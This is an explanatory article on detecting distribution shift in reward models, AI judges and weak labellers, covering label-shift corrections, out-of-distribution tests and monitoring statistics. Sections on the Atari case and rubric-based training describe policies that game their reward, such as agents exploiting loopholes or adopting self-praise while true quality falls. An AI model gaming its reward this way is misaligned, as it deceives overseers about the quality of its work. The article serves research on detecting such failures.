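# Detecting distribution shift in reward models and AI-generated labels

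## Reward models, AI-generated labels and how they shift

Distribution shift is a change in the data a model receives after its developers have built and tested it. It is especially harmful when it affects a labeller, which is any source of scores or labels that developers use to train, select or check another model. Labellers include reward models, language models that grade answers, lightweight classifiers, hand-written rules and people. When a labeller's judgements go wrong, the model that learns from them goes wrong too, and its recorded training score can still improve as this happens. Detecting a shift in time means noticing it before the model that relies on the labeller gets worse.

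### Where the labels come from

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. People find it hard to put such numbers on answers consistently, so developers usually collect comparisons: an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns these choices into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that the annotator prefers A is

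P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Training adjusts the reward model to make −log P small for the choices that annotators made. If the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, P is 0.73 for A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the correction is small; if the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger and in the opposite direction. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the training objective in general. A reward of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and the comparisons only weakly constrain the scores of responses unlike any that the annotators read.

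According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model for text is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a score. An AI judge is an ordinary language model that developers give written grading instructions. It has no extra layer and often no special training. In a well-known example from the textbook, the instructions are to compare two assistants' answers, ignore their order and length, and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. Other judges use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a formula in which the reward is the weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. With weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for clarity, an answer that scores 1 for correctness and 0.5 for clarity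 gets a reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

A weak labeller is even cheaper, and its developers know that it errs more often than the source they trust. The rules combined in *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) are typical. One rule labels sentences from medical papers that mention a chemical and a disease. It outputs "true" if the word "causes" appears between the two with the chemical first, and "false" if the disease comes first. If the word doesn't appear between them, the rule abstains. Snorkel applies many such rules to the same unlabelled data, estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree and disagree, and merges their votes into one probability per sentence. A larger classifier is then trained on those probabilities and learns to handle sentences that no rule covers.

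Labels from any of these sources can influence another model in several ways. The mildest is selection, where a model writes several answers and the labeller picks the best. Developers also use labels to filter a model's training examples. The influence is much stronger in reinforcement learning. The policy (the model being trained) writes responses, the labeller scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats over thousands of batches. A penalty usually discourages the policy from straying far from a frozen copy of its starting point, but each update still changes the responses the labeller scores next.

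### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input to the labeller, typically a prompt with a response, and let y be its label. Let p be the distribution of the data that developers used to build and test the labeller, and let q be the distribution of the data it labels later.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same: p(x) ≠ q(x), but p(y|x) = q(y|x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained only on photographs and then has to label cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

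Label shift is a change in the proportions of the classes while each class looks the same as before (p(y) ≠ q(y), but p(x|y) = q(x|y)). The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses a pandemic as its example. With invented numbers, suppose that 80% of infected people cough and 10% of uninfected people do. When 1% of the population is infected, about 7.5% of people who cough have the infection; when 20% is infected, about 67% of them do. A triage rule from before the outbreak will therefore label too few patients as infected, even though the symptoms of the disease haven't changed.

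Supervision drift is a change in the relation between an input and the label that the labeller gives it. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) defines it as P(y|x,c) ≠ P(y|x,c′), where c and c′ are two contexts, such as two dates or two laboratories. For example, if a manager tells a team that sorts customer reviews to start filing "it was fine" under negative instead of neutral, the same review gets a different label from then on. The older term concept shift covers any change in p(y|x), usually with y taken to be the truth. Shoeibi and colleagues wanted a separate name because a proxy label's relation to the input can change while the underlying truth stays the same.

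A frozen reward model cannot drift in this last sense, because it always gives the same input the same score. Its accuracy can still fall if the mix of prompts changes. For example, a labeller that is right on 90% of ordinary prompts and 60% of unusual ones has an overall accuracy of 88.5% when unusual prompts make up 5% of the traffic, but 78% when they make up 40%.

### Four causes

The simplest cause of shift is that users bring new prompts. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers who collect conversations from users have no guarantee that the sample matches any particular distribution. Users may also ask different questions next month. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models still struggle when the domain or difficulty of the questions changes, or when the reasoning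 in the answers is in a different format.

Shift also arises with the prompts held fixed, because training moves the policy's responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls this the alignment analogue of covariate shift: annotators compared responses from one distribution, and optimization produces another. The movement is not random. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model will typically be inaccurate away from its training data, and that this is where the policy learns to go, since an overrated response earns as much as a good one. (Even a healthy run brings some label shift, because the share of good answers rises.)

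Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons of the policy's current responses. Casper and colleagues warn that training the two models together causes its own distribution shift, which they call auto-induced. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates bulleted lists. The policy writes more lists, so the next round of annotators mostly compares lists with lists. Their choices then provide less information about whether prose would have been better, and the error survives retraining. Developers also have to decide how often to collect new comparisons. Collecting them too often wastes labels, while waiting too long lets the policy shift toward responses that the reward model scores unreliably.

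The third cause is a change in the labeller. A developer may replace the judge, a provider may update the model without changing its name, or someone may edit the instructions. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists silent provider updates separately from input drift, which is sensible because the remedies differ. Small edits matter too. Shan and Shao note that a rubric's wording, its formatting and the form of output it requests can all affect the scores. These changes are the clearest examples of supervision drift, and developers can test for them by giving old inputs to the new judge.

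Finally, the standard of quality can change while the labeller stays the same. Ratner and colleagues saw project teams revise their class definitions as work progressed, which forced them to relabel their data. In radiology, the survey of medical imaging describes a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that might have counted as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. People's preferences about chatbot answers also change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because the change happens outside the training data and somebody has to supply newly labelled examples. Some recent systems rewrite their own rubrics during training, which makes it harder to distinguish a changed standard from a changed labeller. Shan and Shao list criterion drift among the risks.

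### The Atari case

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration of shift through the policy's own training, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduced. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without access to the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds of play, and the reward model learned from up to 6,800 such labels. In most runs the annotator was a program whose preferences followed the true game score.

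Normally the reward model and the agent trained together. For one test, the researchers froze the finished reward model from the best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agent found loopholes that sharply raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. Since the reward model never changed, the failure came entirely from the states the agent reached. The published curves show a single run per game, so they don't show how often this happens.

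With joint training, the annotator could mark down the exploitative clips as soon as they became common, which closed the loopholes. This is compatible with the warning from Casper and colleagues, despite seeming to contradict it, because fresh labels correct an error as long as the policy still produces something better to compare it with.

In an earlier research agenda, Leike and colleagues saw no principled solution to distributional shift. They suggested that in the meantime developers could use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to flag inputs unlike the labeller's training data, and defer to a human operator in those cases. As an alternative, they suggested widening the training data until it covers every relevant case. They reported no experiments on either idea.

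The same pattern appears with language models and AI judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a judge's score plus a bonus for one chosen quirk, such as self-praise. They also logged the score without the bonus. In six of eight set-ups, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it fell or stalled, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two, the model never adopted the quirk.

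A changing policy also does not always make its labeller unreliable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge scored 25,600 answers per run by reporting the probability that each was correct, and an answer key showed which ones were. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the judge did not over-reward the policy on average. However, 100 steps is a short run, and four of the six onsets that Wang and colleagues recorded came later than that, though in a different set-up.

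### What a detector has to achieve

*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2023) describes detection with two times: the change point τ, when the data start to differ, and T, when the detector raises its alarm. The delay is T − τ. For a labeller, a third time matters more, F, when the true quality of the trained model begins to fall. The lead time is F − T, which is negative if the alarm comes after quality has begun to fall. For example, if the policy's responses start to change at step 200, the alarm comes at step 320 and quality begins to fall at step 500, the delay is 120 steps and the lead time is 180.

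A detector can miss a harmful shift or raise a false alarm when no harmful shift has occurred. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and Cobb and Van Looveren stress that whoever responds to the alarms should be able to set the false-alarm rate. Their example is a model that identifies skin lesions in patients whose ages vary over the day. A detector that compares the latest images with the full training set will find a real difference every morning, but it will be useless because the model handles all ages well. By the same reasoning, an alarm triggered only by a change in the policy would have been false in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*.

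The detector results of Wang and colleagues show why lead time needs its own measurement. In a run with an onset at step 478, a monitor that examined training steps in isolation placed the onset at step 332. Their own detector, a language-model agent that compares early and late stages of the training log and then narrows the range, placed it at step 482. The step-by-step monitor missed three of the six runs altogether. In another run, a general coding agent placed the onset at step 158 when the reference was 460, which looks more like a false alarm than an early warning. Wang and colleagues score detectors by absolute distance from the onset, so ten steps early counts the same as ten steps late. That works for finding the onset in a log afterwards, but an engineer deciding whether to stop a live run also needs to know whether the error is early or late.

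Inputs are one of three things a monitor can watch. They are available immediately and need no labels. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) treats a change in inputs as an early indicator of shift when true labels arrive late. However, many input changes are harmless, and some harmful shifts don't change the inputs.

It is just as easy to monitor the labeller's own outputs, through the average reward, the spread of the scores and the share of answers that pass. These measures are ambiguous, though, because the average reward recorded during a run rises both in successful training and in the Atari collapse.

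Agreement with trusted labels, which come from careful human raters or another reference source, measures the problem directly. It is the slowest and most expensive of the three, and the trusted labels have to cover the responses that the policy produces now. Casper and colleagues write that without such labels, overoptimization (the stage at which reward rises while true quality falls) is difficult to detect during training. Even a clear gap between reward and trusted quality does not identify its cause. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, traces the same symptom to faults unrelated to the labeller, such as a mismatch between the prompt formats in training and evaluation.

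## Theory: what can be detected without trusted labels

A labeller's accuracy depends on which inputs arrive, the correct label y for each input, and the label ŷ that the labeller gives it. A developer without trusted labels can observe the inputs and ŷ, but not y. The developer can estimate q(x), the distribution of current inputs, from logged prompts and responses, and q(ŷ), the distribution of the labeller's outputs, from logged scores or verdicts. Neither log contains y, so the developer cannot use them to directly calculate accuracy, which is the probability that ŷ equals y.

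The distribution of a frozen labeller's outputs can change only if the distribution of its inputs changes. So if the distribution of logged verdicts changes while the input distribution stays the same, someone has changed the labeller. However, the inputs can change a great deal without altering the mix of verdicts, because many different inputs receive the same verdict.

A change in the standard of quality does not show up in the logged conversations or the judge's logged verdicts. Suppose a company decides in March that its support assistant must stop promising refunds. Customers ask the same questions, the assistant writes the same replies, and the old judge passes the same share of them. Both distributions match February's, but some of the replies the judge passes promise refunds and should now fail.

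### Why unlabelled data do not determine accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this limit. They consider a developer who knows the old distribution p(x,y) and the new input distribution q(x) exactly, but doesn't know q(y|x), the relation between new inputs and correct labels. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data is then identifiable if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible q(y|x).

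Suppose two versions of q(y|x) both fit everything the developer knows but disagree about the right label for some inputs. A classifier that follows version A is more accurate if A is true than if B is true. The available data are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can give the right accuracy in both. In a related result for weak labels, Shoeibi and colleagues state that under supervision drift, strong performance in one context does not guarantee it in another, even if the features and the training objective stay fixed.

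Accuracy becomes identifiable again if the developer can assume either covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, the developer can reweight the old labelled examples by q(x)/p(x), which measures how much more common each input has become, as long as the old data covers the region where the new inputs fall. Under label shift, the weights are q(y)/p(y), which the developer can estimate from unlabelled data. The developer has to know which assumption holds, because the two can give different error rates from the same data, as Garg and colleagues show with an example using two bell curves.

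A smaller, invented example shows the same thing. A labeller marks every long response as bad and every short one as good. Of 100 old responses, 20 were bad and 80 were good, and 16 in each group were long. The labeller was therefore right about 16 bad responses and 64 good ones, or 80 in total. Later, the share of long responses rises from 32% to 50%.

- Under covariate shift, long responses are still bad half the time and short ones are still good 94% of the time. Accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 72%.
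- Under label shift, 80% of bad responses and 20% of good ones are still long. Half of all responses must now be bad to make half of them long, and accuracy stays at 80%.
- If neither assumption holds, every long response might be good and every short one bad, which would make accuracy zero.

Despite the theorem, an estimator can still work well on the shifts that occur in practice. Garg and colleagues propose one that uses the classifier's confidence. On old labelled data, they choose a confidence threshold so that the share of examples above it equals the known accuracy. They then estimate the new accuracy as the share of new examples above the same threshold. For natural shifts on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. On a set of 17 animal categories, the average error was 4.2 points when the new images showed the same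 subgroups as the training data, but 11.4 points when they showed new subgroups. These tests used image classifiers, but a policy in training also tends to produce new kinds of response, so the larger error is probably closer to what to expect with labellers.

Later work still needs assumptions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on estimating performance has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change originates.

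### A flag rate that stays at 26%

The output log can look completely normal while a labeller gets much worse. Suppose a judge flags bad outputs, and both the share of bad outputs and the judge's ability to catch them change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are bad | 20% | 40% |
| Bad outputs that the judge flags | 90% | 50% |
| Good outputs that the judge flags | 10% | 10% |
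| Flag rate | 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26% | 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 26% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 90% | 74% |
| Bad outputs among those that pass | 2.7% | 27% |

A monitor of the flag rate detects no change, even though the share of bad outputs among those that pass has risen tenfold. A developer who uses the judge to filter training data keeps the outputs that pass, including the bad ones.

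If b is the share of bad outputs and c is the catch rate, many combinations of the two give the same 26% flag rate, namely all those where b × (c − 0.10) = 0.16. At 30% bad outputs, a catch rate of about 63% does so. The judge could therefore deteriorate gradually without changing the flag rate, if the share of bad outputs rose to match. Combinations that only roughly satisfy the equation can also go unnoticed, because in samples of 1,000 outputs the flag rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points.

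A frozen judge's catch rate can still fall if the policy starts making errors that are more convincing than the ones developers used to test the judge. Monitoring the inputs might detect the new style of response, but it could not show whether the responses were worse.

### The label-shift correction

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to recover the true class proportions from a classifier's outputs when label shift is the only change. Apart from label shift itself, they assume that every class that occurs now also occurred in the old data, and that the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. (For a judge with two verdicts, the last condition means that it flags bad outputs and good outputs at different rates.)

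The label-shift assumption does most of the work. The judge reacts to the true class only through the text in front of it. If bad outputs look the same as before, the judge catches the same share of them, and the same goes for its false flags. The old error rates therefore still apply, and

flag rate = catch rate × b + false-flag rate × (1 − b).

Solving for the share of bad outputs gives

b = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

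Before the change, this is (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%, which is correct. After the change, the developer enters the same numbers and again gets 20%, although the true share is 40%. The formula fails because the catch rate has fallen to 50% and the developer is still using 90%. If the share of bad outputs had doubled with the error rates unchanged, the flag rate would have risen to 42% and the formula would have correctly given (0.42 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 40%. With more than two classes, each class has its own equation, and inverting the confusion matrix solves them together.

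Lipton and colleagues also derive a detector. Under their assumptions, the true class proportions have changed if and only if the proportions of the classifier's predictions have changed, so a statistical test on the predictions is enough to detect a change. On images of handwritten digits, the test's false-alarm rate stayed at the chosen level, and the test was nearly as sensitive as one that used the true labels. This equivalence fails in the 26% example because the bad outputs no longer look the way they did.

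Epidemiologists have used the two-class formula since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it again for AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests it in a simulation where the judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Half the answers in the test data were correct, and the estimate stayed unbiased even when the share of correct answers in the labelled sample ranged from 25% to 75%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar test in which the formula's average bias stayed below 0.007, while a method that calibrates the judge's scores directly was off by as much as 0.14.

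These results depend on error rates staying fixed, which both simulations assumed. The developer also needs some trusted labels from the past to measure those rates. In one setting, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labelled examples to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real models that corrected verdicts can rank two models in the wrong order when a judge's error rates differ between them. Two judges graded answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the uncorrected verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The other judge's corrected verdicts put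 Gemma 21.8 points behind.

This happened because both judges graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. The denominator of the formula, which statisticians call Youden's J, was 0.38 for Mistral Large on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. A small J also magnifies every other error. A 2-point error in the flag rate becomes a 2.5-point error in the estimate when J is 0.8, and a 20-point error when J is 0.1. The same problem applies to a policy before and after training, since a judge can grade the two versions with different accuracy. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, which in a training run means collecting trusted labels for the current policy.

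### Reward models and a moving policy

A policy's responses during training rarely satisfy the label-shift assumption, because the policy learns to produce new kinds of good and bad responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead treats the change in responses as covariate shift, assuming that people's preference between any two responses stays the same.

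Let π₁ be the policy whose responses the annotators compared, and let πᵢ be the policy at a later stage. L(θ; π) is the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses from policy π. Let θ° be the parameters that minimise the loss under π₁, and θ* those that minimise it under πᵢ. Then

L(θ°; πᵢ) ≥ L(θ*; πᵢ).

The inequality holds by definition, since θ* is the minimizer. It matters because ordinary reward-model training with unlimited data produces θ°, so more comparisons of the first policy's responses will never close a gap between the two sides. Such a gap generally exists when the reward model is misspecified, meaning no choice of parameters reproduces people's preferences for every possible response.

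For example, suppose readers prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that. If a reward model can only fit a straight line relating reward to length, and it is trained on answers of 100 to 200 words, it learns that longer is better. Ten times as many comparisons in that range wouldn't change this. Once the policy writes 600-word answers, the line that best fits readers' preferences among them slopes down instead of up. Held-out comparisons from before the policy changed wouldn't reveal the problem, because the old line fits them as well as any line can.

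Ackermann and colleagues' remedy is to refit the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight for a pair of responses A and B to the same prompt is

w = [πᵢ(A) / π₁(A)] × [πᵢ(B) / π₁(B)].

If the current policy is three times as likely as the first to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The annotator's preference does not appear in the formula because it is the same under both policies. The developer needs no new labels and can get the probabilities from the two language models instead of estimating them.

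The weights can become enormous. If the current policy makes each of 200 tokens only 5% more likely than before, the whole response becomes more than 17,000 times as likely. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so if that weight is ten times higher, the same guarantee requires roughly a hundred times as many comparisons. In their language-model experiments, they therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 17,000 into about 1.01 and removes nearly all of the correction.

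Their main experiment trained a small model, Pythia 1B, to summarise posts. A larger "gold" reward model replaced human raters in labelling the comparisons and judging the results. Averaged over three runs, the trained model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with standard reinforcement learning and 73.6% of the time with two refits of the reward model during training.

Most of the improvement may come from a change to the penalty rather than from the weights. The penalty usually keeps the policy near its starting point, but in this method each stage measures distance from the previous stage's policy. In a separate comparison with one run per variant, standard training won 59.6% of the time, and changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. The experimental results are therefore weaker evidence for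 reweighting than the headline figures suggest, though the theoretical argument doesn't depend on them.

Large weights show that the old comparisons barely cover the policy's current responses, but they can't show whether the reward model scores them correctly.

### Statistics from the labeller's outputs

Liu and colleagues recommend that engineers track four statistics while a reward model is in use. They do not give miss or false-alarm rates for them, but the theory shows what each can reveal:

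| Statistic | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Covariate shift that moves the scores; a changed labeller | Which of these happened; errors that receive ordinary scores |
| Rejection rate | Label shift, if the error rates are fixed; a stricter or more lenient labeller | A rise in bad outputs that a lower catch rate cancels out |
| Disagreement among labellers | Covariate shift towards inputs that they judge differently; a change to one of them | Errors that they share |
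| High reward with weak independent support | Responses that the labeller overrates, often because the policy has shifted | Good responses that it underrates; errors that also pass the independent check |

The spread of the scores can be informative, as well as their average. In an experiment described by Liu and colleagues, a reward model's scores varied far more on multiplications of large random numbers, which its training data were unlikely to contain, than on familiar inputs. However, retraining can cause a false alarm, because the new reward model may score every response higher without changing which responses it prefers.

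Some monitors track the labeller's confidence instead. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, points out that such a monitor ignores harmless changes in the inputs but misses the labeller's confident errors. Training a policy for high scores may well produce such errors.

For rejection rates, DataEval offers a chi-squared test that compares how often each label occurs in two datasets. With 1,000 outputs in each, a rise in the flag rate from 26% to 42% gives a statistic of 57, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. In the example where the flag rate stays at 26%, the statistic is zero. A significant result in DataEval is meant to indicate that the class proportions have changed. It does if the labels are correct, but if they are a labeller's own verdicts, a change in the labeller's error rates could equally be the cause.

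Disagreement between labellers guarantees a minimum level of error, which the other statistics don't. If two labellers give opposite pass-or-fail verdicts on 30% of outputs, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 30% and at least one labeller is wrong on 15% or more of outputs. This bound requires no trusted labels or assumptions about the shift, but it doesn't identify the worse labeller. Low disagreement also doesn't prove that both are accurate.

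Garg and colleagues tested how well disagreement estimates the error rate, using pairs of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. On Amazon reviews, the disagreement estimate was off by 17.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for their confidence method. On the animal categories, it was off by 9.9 points for familiar subgroups and 23.5 for new ones. Models trained on the same data probably make many of the same mistakes, so labellers from different sources should make a better pair. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, with a proof that holds under certain assumptions about how the distribution changes.

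High reward with weak support comes closest to measuring overoptimization. An engineer might take the 1% of programs with the highest rewards and count how many fail unit tests that were not used in training. Some will fail even in a healthy run, because selecting the highest scores also selects programs that the labeller happened to overrate. The engineer therefore needs a failure rate from early in training for comparison.

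*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) argues that no single metric can characterise supervision drift, so it combines several signals. A lending model, for example, can still rank applicants correctly after its estimated probabilities have drifted, so checking only the ranking would miss the problem. But combining signals doesn't help with the company that changed its refund policy, because all four statistics stay the same unless someone updates the independent check to match the new policy.

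## Theory: density estimates, distances and two-sample tests

Detecting covariate shift usually starts with a reference sample of prompts and responses from the data developers used to build and test the labeller. A detector then scores how much each new input differs from the sample. The score can come from the input's probability under a fitted model, a classifier that distinguishes new data from old, or distances between texts. Other tests compare whole batches.

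### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model can produce new examples, and many such models also give the probability of any example that a user supplies. A language model calculates it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The developer fits the model to the reference sample and flags a new text if log p(x) is too low, for example lower than for 99% of held-out reference texts. This method needs no labels and no examples of shifted data. Most of the computation goes into training the model, and scoring a new text takes one pass through it. Because long texts have lower probabilities than short ones, developers often use perplexity, which averages over tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8.

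This method can fail badly, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a generative image model, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used it to score test photographs from CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per image, and an alarm for low likelihood would have flagged the familiar photographs first.

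Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 as more likely.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less. The same effect appears with a single bell curve fitted to data with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average log-density is −1.42 on such data but −1.04 on new data with mean 0 and variance 0.25, because the new values cluster near the peak. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts the house-number result whatever the model's parameters are. Making images greyer also raised their likelihood, and images of one constant colour scored highest, at 0.59 bits. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*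 (2021) likewise describes the problem as most likely when the new data are simpler than the training data.

The closest equivalent in text is probably a repetitive or formulaic response, whose tokens are easy to predict. A policy can drift towards such responses if the reward model scores them highly. Perplexity can also rank texts the wrong way round. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) gave CNN and Daily Mail articles to a summariser trained on BBC articles. They measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random shifted example above a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The perplexity of the summaries had an AUROC of 41.7% on these articles and 82.6% on Reddit posts.

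### Typical sets and likelihood ratios

In many dimensions, samples from a distribution almost never fall near the point where its density is highest. For example, a bell curve in d independent dimensions, each with variance 1, has its highest density at the mean. But nearly all samples lie about √d from the mean (about 55 for 3,072 dimensions), because there is far more space at that distance than near the centre. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. An input can have a higher density than anything in this set and still be nothing like the data.

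Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. It treats likelihoods that are too high as just as suspicious as likelihoods that are too low. For a batch of M inputs, the test statistic is

ε = | −(1/M) × Σ log p(xₘ) − H |,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. To set the threshold, the developer repeatedly draws batches of M examples from held-out reference data and takes the value of ε that 99% of the batches stay below. Almost all of this work can happen before any new data arrive.

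With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, which consists of similar photographs in 100 categories, even with 150 images per batch. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 photographs had nearly the same distribution, so no threshold on the likelihood could separate the two groups, whether the test flagged high values, low values or both.

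Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, started from the same mismatch between typical and high-density regions and proposed another outlier test. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, question the typical-set account and instead attribute the failures to models that estimate the density wrongly. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example of how this can happen. The best-fitting bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it gives 0 the highest likelihood, although 0 is very unusual in the real data. Data clustered around −1 and +1 would produce such a fit.

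A different remedy is to remove the part of the likelihood that has nothing to do with content. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the likelihood of a picture depended heavily on how much of it was black background, with a correlation of 0.85. They trained a second model, p₀, on copies of the training data in which they had replaced some of the values at random, typically 10–20%. The noise destroys the meaningful patterns but leaves the general statistics largely intact. The score is

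log p(x) − log p₀(x).

A black background is equally easy for both models to predict, so its contribution cancels. The AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4% for a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and from 9.5% to 93% for one trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers.

The improvement was smaller in a more realistic test. Ren and colleagues trained on DNA fragments from ten known classes of bacteria and tried to detect fragments from classes discovered later. The ratio raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%. Detection was harder when the new bacteria were more closely related to known ones, and new bacteria often are close relatives. The method also needs a second model and a suitable amount of noise, which Ren and colleagues chose using other out-of-distribution data. A developer who doesn't know what shift to expect has to simulate such data or guess how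 much noise to use.

### Density depends on the representation

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even if the model were exactly right. Suppose f converts each input x into another form without losing information. The density of the converted input is then

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |J(x)|,

where |J(x)| measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching an area lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density.

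Suppose a feature x of a response takes values between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so the response at 0.1 looks like the anomaly. If the developer logs x³ instead, the density becomes 2/(3x), which is 0.74 at x = 0.9 and 6.67 at x = 0.1. Now the response at x = 0.9 looks like the anomaly, even though the responses are unchanged and x and x³ can each be calculated from the other.

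Le Lan and Dinh prove that a conversion of this kind can give the points almost any chosen densities. In two or more dimensions, a conversion can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. Testing for typicality doesn't avoid this problem, because one conversion makes the density the same everywhere, so every point counts as typical.

The conversion doesn't change a ratio of two densities, since both are divided by the same |J(x)|. However, the developer has to choose the second density, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by proving that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which foreign distributions matter.

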